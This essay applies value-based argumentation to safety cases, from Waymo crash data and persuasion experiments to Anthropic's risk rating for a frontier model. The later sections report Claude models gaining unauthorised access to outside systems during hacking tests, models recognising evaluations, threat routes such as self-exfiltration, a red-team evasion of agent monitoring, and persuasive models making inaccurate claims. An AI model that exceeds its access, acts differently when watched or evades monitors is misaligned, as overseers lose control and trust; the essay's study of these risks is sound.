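Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, studied 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the distance studied, that is about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer crashes would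 be about four in a million.

In 2025, members of the same team reported that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer causing injury to pedestrians. Chance is not a plausible explanation for these results. Even an audience with a threshold of 0.99 could accept that the cars injure fewer people in the areas they serve, provided it trusts the benchmarks and the crash reports.

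The benchmarks are more reliable for injuries than for small bumps. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, as Waymo (2023) pointed out, while the sensors on Waymo's cars detect the slightest contact. In data Waymo had published by August 2025, 41% of its reported collisions changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour, and the company could find no comparable figures for human drivers.

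The companies are legally required to report their own crashes to the national road-safety regulator, but Cruise didn't mention in one of these reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in only one or two deaths over that distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about another company's cars.

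Crash figures do not cover the fire department's original complaint either, because a stationary car may never appear in injury statistics, even if a fire engine is stuck behind it. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

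## Experiments on persuasion: do people accept arguments by their values?

A value-based framework can be used to work out which arguments people with a given ranking of values should accept, but they may not accept those arguments in practice. The robotaxi dispute cannot test whether they do, because the sides taken by San Francisco's fire chief and a CPUC commissioner are our only basis for guessing how each ranked the values. A test has to measure people's values separately from their verdicts. A few researchers have tried this, mostly with topics less technical than a safety case.

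### A chatbot that argues for cycling

In *Comfort or safety?*, Hadoux and Hunter (2019) built a chatbot to persuade people to cycle to work. Users picked objections such as "Cycling in the city is dangerous" from a menu, and the chatbot answered each one. When it had several possible answers, it chose the one that addressed the concern the user was likely to care about most. The possible concerns were time, fitness, health, the environment, safety, comfort, the user's own finances and the city's economy.

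The main experiment had 99 participants, all British residents with jobs who did not already walk or cycle to work. Fifty used this chatbot, and 49 used one that chose its answers at random. Everyone rated cycling to work on a scale from −5 to 5 before and after the conversation.

| | Answers chosen by concern | Answers chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Became more favourable | 26% | 22% |
| Became less favourable | 12% | 24% |
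| Average change | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Went from against to in favour | 6% | 6% |
| Went from in favour to against | 0% | 4% |

The average changes differ by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and most people in both groups did not change. Choosing answers by concern helped mainly by putting fewer people off cycling, 6 instead of 12.

Hadoux and Hunter report that the difference is statistically significant, with a *p*-value below 0.035. But their test treats the first group's results as the exact expected rates, so it allows for chance only in the second group. A standard test that allows for chance in both groups gives a *p*-value of about 0.27, meaning that two equally persuasive chatbots would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time.

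The chatbot predicted these 99 people's concerns instead of asking about them. It based its predictions on a personality test and demographic details, using the answers of an earlier group. For 17 of the 22 pairs of concerns it compared, it made the same prediction for everybody. Any advantage it had may therefore have come from using popular concerns and avoiding unpopular ones, like the city's economy, rather than from matching each person's own ranking. A follow-up, *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021), compared a system that considered both beliefs and concerns with one that ignored both, so it could not isolate the effect of concerns either.

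The 49 members of the earlier group compared the concerns two at a time, and only 11 gave answers that formed a consistent order. Another 11 gave partly circular answers but still had a clear favourite or set of favourites. The other 27 had no clear favourite, because of circular preferences, ties or pairs they could not compare. Bench-Capon's proof that an audience reaches one answer assumes a complete and consistent ranking, which most of these people did not give, even on a subject as familiar as getting to work.

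Another difference is that the chatbot used concerns to choose what to say next, whereas values in Bench-Capon's model determine which attacks succeed. At the end, the chatbot asked people how they felt about cycling, not which arguments they accepted. The results weakly support the advice to appeal to what an audience cares about, but they don't test Bench-Capon's rule for defeat.

### The insulin case in Argentina

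Bodanza and Freidin (2023) tested that rule in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*. They gave 64 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, the first four arguments about Carla's insulin, with Hal renamed Martina. In this version nothing attacks argument D, that someone too poor to pay may still take the insulin, so every audience should accept it, but only about 1% of the students did. The most common answer, given by 31%, was to accept A and C, which both audiences accept before Christie adds D.

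The students may have been thinking of objections that were not on the list. When Bodanza and Freidin invited another 62 students to add a missing argument, 19 wrote something, and 11 of those opposed D. Several wrote that Carla might die without her insulin, which is similar to Bench-Capon's argument F. Someone who rejects D for that reason could still be following the model, but using an argument that the experimenters didn't supply.

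A third group of 56 students considered a criminal trial. One argument was that the defendant should be convicted because the evidence showed guilt, and the other was that the evidence could not be used because it had been obtained illegally. Bodanza and Freidin then compared three ways of predicting which arguments each student would accept, based on that student's answers about values and defeats.

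| Basis of the prediction | Insulin, first group | Insulin, second group | Illegal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and values (Bench-Capon) | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Attacks only (Dung) | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
| Values only | 71.9% | 62.9% | 59.8% |

They conclude that people accept arguments that promote the values they care about, with little regard for which argument attacks which. The trial supports this, since all three methods did about equally well with the first group. The insulin case does not, because Bench-Capon's model did better than values alone with the second group. However, the model's figure for that group leaves out students who gave any argument more than one value.

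The trial also bears on whether people still accept an objection they have overridden. No argument attacks the objection about illegal evidence, so the model predicts that everyone will accept it, including those who would convict anyway. But of the nine students who ranked evidence above legality and agreed about which argument promoted which value, eight accepted only the argument for conviction. Amgoud and Vesic's approach predicts this result, and the result counts against Atkinson and Bench-Capon's view that a decision-maker still accepts the objection.

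The wording may explain some of this. Students were asked which argument they would accept "as the winner", which suggests choosing one. The objection also contained a decision, that the evidence "cannot be used to convict". Like the privacy objection to speed cameras, it would have been easier to accept alongside the opposite verdict if it had contained only a reason. In earlier work that Bodanza and Freidin summarise, Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus found that a significant share of people did accept arguments that attacked each other, perhaps in some cases to appear impartial.

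In a final experiment, 74 students read two versions of a trial with the same pattern of attacks, one arguing for conviction and the other for acquittal. About a fifth of them changed how they weighed evidence against legality, usually in the direction that favoured the defendant. For these students, the ranking of values and the preferred verdict seem to have influenced each other. Similarly, a developer who is asked to rank safety against speed after deciding to launch is likely to let that decision influence the ranking.

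### Tailoring an argument to the person

Much larger experiments have tested whether language models are more persuasive when given information about the person they are talking to. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

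| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Using ten times the computing power to train it | 1.59 (estimate) |
| Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick its most persuasive replies (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, with different training | 3.50 |

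Tailoring had a real but small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, and none added a full point.

Tailoring an argument to personal data differs from tailoring it to values. The models received each user's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age, education, party and ideology, but not the user's ranking of values. A model could fail because it inferred the ranking wrongly, because it inferred it correctly but argued badly, or because people do not accept arguments by their values. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The result still has some relevance, because the users' written reasons may well have revealed some of their values.

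In a closer test, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. When they told it to connect the policy to the listener's core moral values, it persuaded people significantly less than when they simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. This is evidence against the idea that appealing to values reliably persuades people. But the model still had to work out what those values were, and talking about them may have left less room for facts. Conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional checkable claim.

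That finding suggests that many of these political disagreements were partly about facts, or that people are impressed by a large number of claims. The second possibility is worrying because the claims were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, against 78% under other instructions. A developer could likewise win over a reviewer with a long list of test results without answering the reviewer's objection.

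Other studies of tailoring had equally mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) added a comparison that the cycling experiment lacked by giving some people a charity appeal tailored to the wrong person. Those appeals did worst in both studies, but correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested arguments about the 2016 American presidential candidates that appealed to liberal or conservative moral values. In its second study, the predicted interaction was not significant on two of three measures and was marginally significant on the third.

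*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied ordinary arguments instead of experiments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes it. The values expressed in the first exchange did not predict who would earn a delta, but those expressed by the end of the conversation did. Each standard deviation increase in the distance between the two people's values was associated with about 32% lower odds of a delta.

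This could mean that successful persuaders find out what the other person cares about and appeal to it. It could also mean that people who are being persuaded start to talk like the person persuading them. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave both sides more time to express the same values, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

### Do people agree about the labels?

All these tests depend on knowing which value an argument promotes. Hadoux and Hunter asked 18 people to match each argument about cycling with one of the eight concerns. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Everyone linked the price of cycling clothes to personal finances. But for the argument that cycle lanes cause traffic jams, seven people chose time, four chose the environment and four chose the city's economy.

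The Argentine students disagreed more. Bench-Capon assigns the label "property" to argument C, that Hal must compensate Carla. Only one of the first 64 students chose that label alone, while 38% chose life and 31% chose both. The question format also affected the answers. In the first experiment, 11% linked argument D to life alone, but 69% did in the second, after Bodanza and Freidin replaced a list of options with a grid to tick.

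Computer scientists have tried to automate the labelling of arguments by value. In 2022 Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published a collection of arguments from several cultures, labelled with the values behind them, and trained the language model BERT to predict the labels. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments from sources including religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. Three paid workers checked each argument against 54 values. A crude method that assigns every value to every argument scored lower on the larger collection than on the original, but BERT scored higher because it had more examples to learn from.

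The collection became the basis of ValueEval, a 2023 competition in which programs sorted arguments into 20 broader categories of value. One entry, *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Fang, 2023), called human values "inherently subjective" and argued that a program should therefore learn from the values' definitions as well as from labelled examples.

Scoring a program against a single set of correct labels hides the disagreement among the people who supplied them. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) studies that disagreement and tries to identify the arguments whose values people see differently. Most users of newer models still want one answer. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, for example, had GPT-4o mini label every comment for 19 values. They cited earlier work in which such labels closely matched human ones once researchers stopped distinguishing weak from strong expressions of a value. But a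 program that matches the typical reader cannot show whether a particular developer and regulator read an argument the same way.

If people disagree about which value an argument promotes, they may not share a framework, and comparing their rankings of values will mislead. Suppose a robotaxi company and a fire chief both rank life first, disabled people's independence second and smooth traffic last. An argument for more robotaxis appeals to independence, and the objection is that stalled cars block the road. The fire chief labels the objection "life", because fire engines use the road, so it defeats the argument. The company labels it "traffic", so it fails. An observer who assumed that both had labelled it "life" would wrongly conclude that the company ranked independence above life.

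### Regulators and engineers

No regulators or engineers judged a safety case in these experiments. The participants were students, paid survey-takers and Reddit users, and there are reasons to expect professionals to behave differently. A nuclear inspector has to give written reasons and may have more practice than a student at approving a plant while recording a sound objection to it. An inspector may also apply an employer's ranking of values at work and a different one at home.

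A useful experiment would collect each person's ranking of values well before they saw the safety case, because the students' rankings shifted with the verdict at stake. Participants would also label the arguments and estimate the risk, so that differences over labels or facts were not mistaken for differences in values. They would answer separately whether an objection was sound and whether the system should go ahead.

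Rival theories would have to predict different responses to the arguments. For example, an engineer who ranks life first might read that a reactor should start up this winter because hospitals need the power, and then that its shutdown system failed two of its last ten tests. Both arguments are about saving lives. If people accept whatever promotes their highest value, the engineer will accept both, but in Bench-Capon's model the second defeats the first.

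## Releasing a frontier AI model: one safety case, three audiences

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. This is roughly the risk that the model causes catastrophic damage by acting in ways its developers would object to. The company also reported that the model often recognises tests, which makes good test results less reassuring. Outsiders had already reviewed and disputed the reasoning behind the rating, and some soon attacked the company itself. Much of the disagreement is about facts.

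### The argument for "low"

The November assessment updates Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), which contains the full argument. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (the company's account of how Claude should behave). Applying this definition requires a value judgement, because reasonable people disagree about what is objectionable.

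Anthropic then considers three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment that it has reason to think exists. The other two are kinds it doesn't know about: pervasive misalignment, which appears in a broad range of situations, so tests would probably reveal it, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is *p* × *h* × *u*, where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three.

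Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many of the documents AI companies publish with new models, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this formula is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure its factors. Anthropic estimates them in words, through eight claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now, but the evidence is weak |
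| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable, if only catastrophes count |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about some of the reasons |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but the reasons are weak |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical of several steps |
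| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Disagrees |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat | Disagrees |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | Enough by itself to rule out a rating of "very low" |

Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low" but rejects two of the claims that support it. Asking readers only whether they accept the rating would not reveal this disagreement.

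The objection to Claim 6 is that pervasive misalignment nobody knows about has already escaped detection, so safeguards that depend on detecting it will probably fail too. For illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment that would cause a catastrophe, and safeguards normally prevent 90% of such catastrophes. The risk is then 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. But if misalignment that escaped the tests would usually escape the safeguards as well, they might prevent only 20%, and the risk would be 0.8%. Nuclear assessors also look for this kind of shared failure.

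Claim 7 rests on a list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research, copying itself out of the company or influencing decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz replies that showing that these eight dangers are under control is poor evidence about a danger nobody anticipated.

The rating had been "very low" until August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in tests of its models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

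Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth among transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Mowshowitz objects that the company noticed the first three only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The larger search is good evidence that few such incidents have happened, but it does not show that Anthropic would notice the next one in time to stop it.

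### When the model recognises a test

Anthropic audits its models by putting them in many simulated situations and reading the transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, it also used tools that show some of what happens inside the model. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made.

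Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit makes it look safer than it is. But a model that thinks its surroundings aren't real may do things it would refuse to do to a real target, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

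The 43% figure alone does not show that the audit failed. If a model had a 43% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it would recognise ten in a row only about once in 4,600 tries, so a badly misaligned model would soon misbehave in a test it did not recognise. But recognition may not be random, because the scenarios that offer a model a tempting chance to do serious harm may also look the most artificial. Mowshowitz argues that test awareness undermines an audit most when the model is dangerous, which is when the audit matters most.

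### What outside reviewers checked

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but METR made no redactions and changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced terms that give independent evaluators more access.

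In March, METR had reviewed a similar report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

Before the release of Mythos 5.2 itself, METR (2026) assessed a different risk, the model's ability to do AI research. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate that research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

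A reviewer who only reads a report can find gaps in its reasoning but has to take most of the evidence on trust. One METR researcher instead spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, got past the monitoring with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The test took place months before the release of Mythos 5.2.

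### The critics in November

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively accepts the low rating for misalignment but rejects Anthropic's decision that the model has not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. This is consistent with METR's earlier doubt about full automation, since AI could nearly double the pace of research without replacing the researchers. The dispute is partly about the size of the speed-up and partly about what the threshold means.

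A broader attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, which led the effort, gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

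The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Verdon with the e/acc movement, which favours this acceleration. Soares and Verdon probably rank protection and progress very differently, but they can support the same conclusion for different reasons, like the two audiences who both let Hal take the insulin.

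The statement is about the company rather than Mythos 5.2, so someone could sign it and still agree that this model's risk is low. The table separates the main disagreements, including those about the company.

| Disagreement | Kind | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can current models act covertly? | Fact | Better tests of what they can hide |
| How does recognising a test change what Mythos 5.2 does? | Fact | Comparing its behaviour when it does and does not recognise the same test |
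| Would monitoring stop a misaligned model? | Fact | Outside tests of the company's own systems |
| Has the model crossed the AI research threshold? | Fact, and the meaning of the threshold | Measuring the speed-up and stating the threshold more clearly |
| Has Anthropic weakened its pledges? | Mostly fact | Comparing the old and new versions |
| Are the model's benefits worth a low risk of catastrophe? | Values | No further test result |
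| Should a company race to build what it warns against? | Both | Partly, evidence about what rivals would do without it |

### Four arguments about release

The framework below is a simplified reconstruction of the dispute, meant to show how values could affect the decision. Neither Anthropic nor the critics set out their arguments as attacks between labelled values, and none of the rankings comes from a survey of a real organisation.

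| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R: Release the model, because people will benefit from it | benefit | none |
| D: Do not release it, because tests cannot rule out danger | protection | R |
| M: Monitoring contains the danger | protection | D |
| C: No outsider has checked the monitoring | accountability | M |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes some of the benefits behind R. In pre-release testing, the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and it solved two open problems in black hole physics.

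The attacks form a single chain, from C to M to D to R. M always defeats D, because the two arguments have the same value. C defeats M unless the audience ranks protection above accountability, and D defeats R unless the audience ranks benefit above protection. Nothing attacks C, so every audience accepts it.

| Ranking, highest first | Accepted arguments | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, protection, accountability | C, M, R | Yes |
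| Benefit, accountability, protection | C, D, R | Yes |
| Protection, benefit, accountability | C, M, R | Yes |
| Protection, accountability, benefit | C, M, R | Yes |
| Accountability, benefit, protection | C, D, R | Yes |
| Accountability, protection, benefit | C, D | No |

Suppose the developer has the first ranking, the regulator the fourth and a public critic the last. The developer and the regulator accept exactly the same arguments, even though the developer puts benefit first and the regulator puts it last. Only the critic rejects the release, because the critic does not accept monitoring that has not been checked as an answer to the danger, and considers the danger more important than the benefit.

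The audiences in the second and fifth rows also approve the release, even though they accept that tests cannot rule out danger and that nobody has shown the monitoring to be adequate. A published decision that gave only the verdict would hide this very different basis for approval.

### An outside check, or a different label

Now suppose an outside body checks the monitoring. This adds an argument O, labelled "fact", that attacks C. Every audience ranks fact first, so O defeats C under all six rankings. With C defeated, M is accepted, D is rejected and R becomes objectively acceptable. The critic now agrees to the release without reordering any values. A developer who wants to persuade such a critic would do better to arrange the check than to argue that accountability should rank lower.

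But O establishes only that a check took place, and the inspectors might have found faults. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring did find ways round it. If we add this finding as a further fact, W, it attacks M and defeats it for every audience. Nothing then defeats D, so R survives only for audiences that rank benefit above protection. Three of the six rankings do, including the developer's but not the regulator's.

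METR qualified its own finding by saying that current models would probably get caught. If we call this L and let it attack W, M stands again and every audience accepts the release. Whether L still holds for Mythos 5.2 is another factual question, because METR was judging earlier models. C is therefore too simple a description of Anthropic, where an outsider had tested the monitoring, though not with this model.

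The regulator's verdict in the original framework is also suspicious. The complaint about unchecked monitoring fails because the regulator values protection more than accountability. Yet someone who cares most about protecting people has the most reason to want the monitoring checked, because an untested safeguard may not work, however much the regulator values protection.

The verdict can depend on which value C is labelled with. If C means that unchecked monitoring may fail, it is an argument about protection, and relabelling it that way makes its attack on M succeed for every audience. M then fails, D stands, and R again depends on ranking benefit above protection. The regulator now rejects the release, although neither its ranking nor the facts have changed. People often disagree about such labels, as they did in the experiments on cycling and insulin.

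C may also combine the worry that the monitoring may fail with the complaint that a company should not release a powerful system on its own word, even if its safeguards are excellent. That complaint does belong under accountability, but it is an objection to the release itself, so it should attack R. If C is split this way, release is accepted only under the two rankings that put benefit first. The developer, regulator and critic columns below use the same rankings as before.

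| Version of the debate | Rankings that accept release | Developer | Regulator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, D, M and C | 5 of 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| With O | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With O and W | 3 of 6 | Yes | No | No |
| With O, W and L | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C relabelled "protection", without O | 3 of 6 | Yes | No | No |
| C split in two, without O | 2 of 6 | Yes | No | No |

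### Amounts of danger and other options

The developer in the table always approves the release because it ranks benefit first. No argument labelled "protection" or "accountability" can defeat R, even if the argument is that there is a 50% chance that the release causes a catastrophe. A modeller could solve this in the same way as for the cost of a reactor's cooling system, by giving small and large dangers separate values. A developer could then rank benefit above small dangers but below large ones.

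Anthropic has no plans to release the stronger model it calls Model 2. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons. The company may have specialised the model for internal tasks, or may consider it too capable or too dangerous to release. Without knowing which reason applies, we can't infer from the decision how Anthropic ranks benefit against protection.

Anthropic is using Model 2 itself, and much of the August report's argument about safeguards concerns use inside the company. Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely by comparison. If so, refusing to release the model would leave most of the danger in place.

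A modeller could add this to the framework as a fact that attacks D. D would then fail for every audience, and R would be objectively acceptable. But someone who accepted the fact might equally conclude that the company should restrict its own use of the model, and nobody can derive that conclusion from a framework that only covers whether Anthropic should release it. The speed-camera model had the same limitation.

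A developer can also release a model in more than one way. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions could reduce the harm that people do with the model, but they do much less to address the possibility that the model itself is misaligned.

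### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Anthropic's rating of "low" gives no figure, unlike Britain's published limits on nuclear risk. Two readers could both accept the rating while one takes it to mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million. They might then disagree about the release without realising that they had understood the risk differently.

AI companies more often set capability thresholds, which describe the model abilities that would trigger stricter precautions. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), recommended that companies first state how much risk would be too much and use that to choose the capability thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the main basis for companies' decisions. Their approach would start from a number like Buhl and colleagues' sample limit.

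Under its own framework, Anthropic writes the thresholds, can change them, and decides whether a model has crossed them. The August report lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable. The second worries him more, because the new threshold depends only on whether a model could replace scarce human experts, and a model might be dangerous in another way. He also wants Anthropic to say what test result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the biological threshold.

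He expects companies to relax a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short of the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But he objects that the thresholds began as promises about what a company would do in a given situation, and a promise doesn't bind a company much if the company can revise it when that situation arrives. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of the risk reports but had not asked for one of the August report.

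The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic has signed, also starts with the company's own criteria. Companies that accept its safety and security chapter agree to define risk tiers, explain how they decide which risks are acceptable, and not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. They send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so officials can question those criteria. But the code has no equivalent of Britain's numerical limits.

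Another choice is whether to count the whole risk from a model or only the risk it adds to a world in which other companies release similar ones. Anthropic's August report considers both. A company deciding what difference its own release will make needs to know the added risk. But if ten companies each release a model that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the combined chance is about 1 in 100. Every company might accept its own share even though hardly anyone would accept the total. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects to trying to build self-improving AI at all, and assessing one model at a time cannot answer that objection.

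### What experts and the public expect

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts through AI conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Feel more excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
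| Feel more concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public but almost as likely to worry about weak regulation. Many of them seem to expect large benefits and still want somebody to supervise the companies, so it would be a mistake to assume that experts as a group share the developer's ranking of values.

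The 2026 poll that Austin cited, in which most Americans favoured a pause, is consistent with the public's answers to Pew. But neither survey asked people to rank benefit, protection and accountability, or to judge a particular model. The first row of the table shows what people predict rather than what they prefer. A person who expects little good from AI can reject R because its factual premise seems false to them, while an expert who ranks the values the same way accepts it.

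## Whose ranking should count?

A better survey could show how the public ranks benefit, protection and accountability. But a regulator who knew exactly how the developer, the neighbours and the voters each ranked these values would still have to decide which ranking to use.

### Persuading and deliberating

Whose ranking should count may depend on what the parties are trying to do. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) gives the example of three colleagues choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food as cheaply as possible, and Jane wants good food that is also healthy.

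In one version, Harry tries to persuade Jane and George to go to the Thai Palace. Neither of them cares that it serves Thai food, so he tells Jane that Thai food has lots of vegetables, and tells George that dinner there costs no more than at La Zingara, an Italian restaurant, even with a $10 cab fare. Both agree to go. A person being persuaded can judge a proposal entirely by their own preferences and ignore the persuader's.

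In the other version, the three diners deliberate. Nobody starts out committed to a restaurant, and nobody may insist on their own test of a good one. They build a shared test, adding a condition when one person suggests it and another endorses it. They settle on good food, atmosphere, wine and a short journey, and go to La Zingara. Their tastes are the same in both versions, but the group chooses a different restaurant in each.

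No one's original test included the short journey. Walton and colleagues accept that the best option for a group may not be the best for any of its members. But the result of a shared test can depend on small details. La Zingara is closer than the Thai Palace but slower to serve, so by the paper's figures an evening there takes 95 minutes, against 70 at the Thai Palace. If the group had counted the meal as well as the journey, the Thai Palace would have won on time.

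A safety case resembles persuasion because the developer makes a proposal and has the burden of proof. The reviewer's ranking of values therefore determines the verdict, and the developer has to argue in terms of that ranking. In *Agreeing to Differ* (2002), Bench-Capon points out that speakers may need to use arguments they don't find persuasive themselves. He considers this sincere as long as they believe the conclusion on other grounds. A developer who wants to release a model for its benefits could therefore present its monitoring as the reason to a regulator who prioritizes protection, provided its claims about the monitoring are true.

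But George can insist on a cheap dinner because he is paying for it. A regulator approves a reactor on behalf of the people who live near it, and so needs some other justification for using a particular ranking. We can know whom the developer has to persuade without knowing whether that person's ranking is the right one to use.

Deliberation seems fairer, since no participant's ranking has priority. But it needs participants willing to give up their own tests, and a developer with a launch date has usually already committed. If the parties simply combine the rankings they brought, they face the same problems as the panel on diesel cars.

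### Is this relativism?

Value-based argumentation does not imply that all verdicts are equally good, even if each audience should accept whatever follows from its own ranking. Every audience has to put facts first, so valuing electricity more highly does not make a dangerous reactor safe. Some arguments hold under every ranking, as Hal's claim to the insulin did in Coleman's debate. A critic can also question whether a value is legitimate. For example, if a developer listed "beating our rivals to market" as a value, a reviewer might refuse to rank it.

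The framework cannot settle which values and rankings are legitimate. Bench-Capon assumes that every value in it has some force for everyone, so the modeller has to remove an illegitimate value before the debate starts. The modeller can also exclude some rankings, since Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow the set of audiences to include only some of the possible ones. One such restriction requires facts to come first, and another might forbid ranking a company's profits above its neighbours' lives. Someone would have to defend the second with a moral argument, because the calculation works just as well with an unjust restriction.

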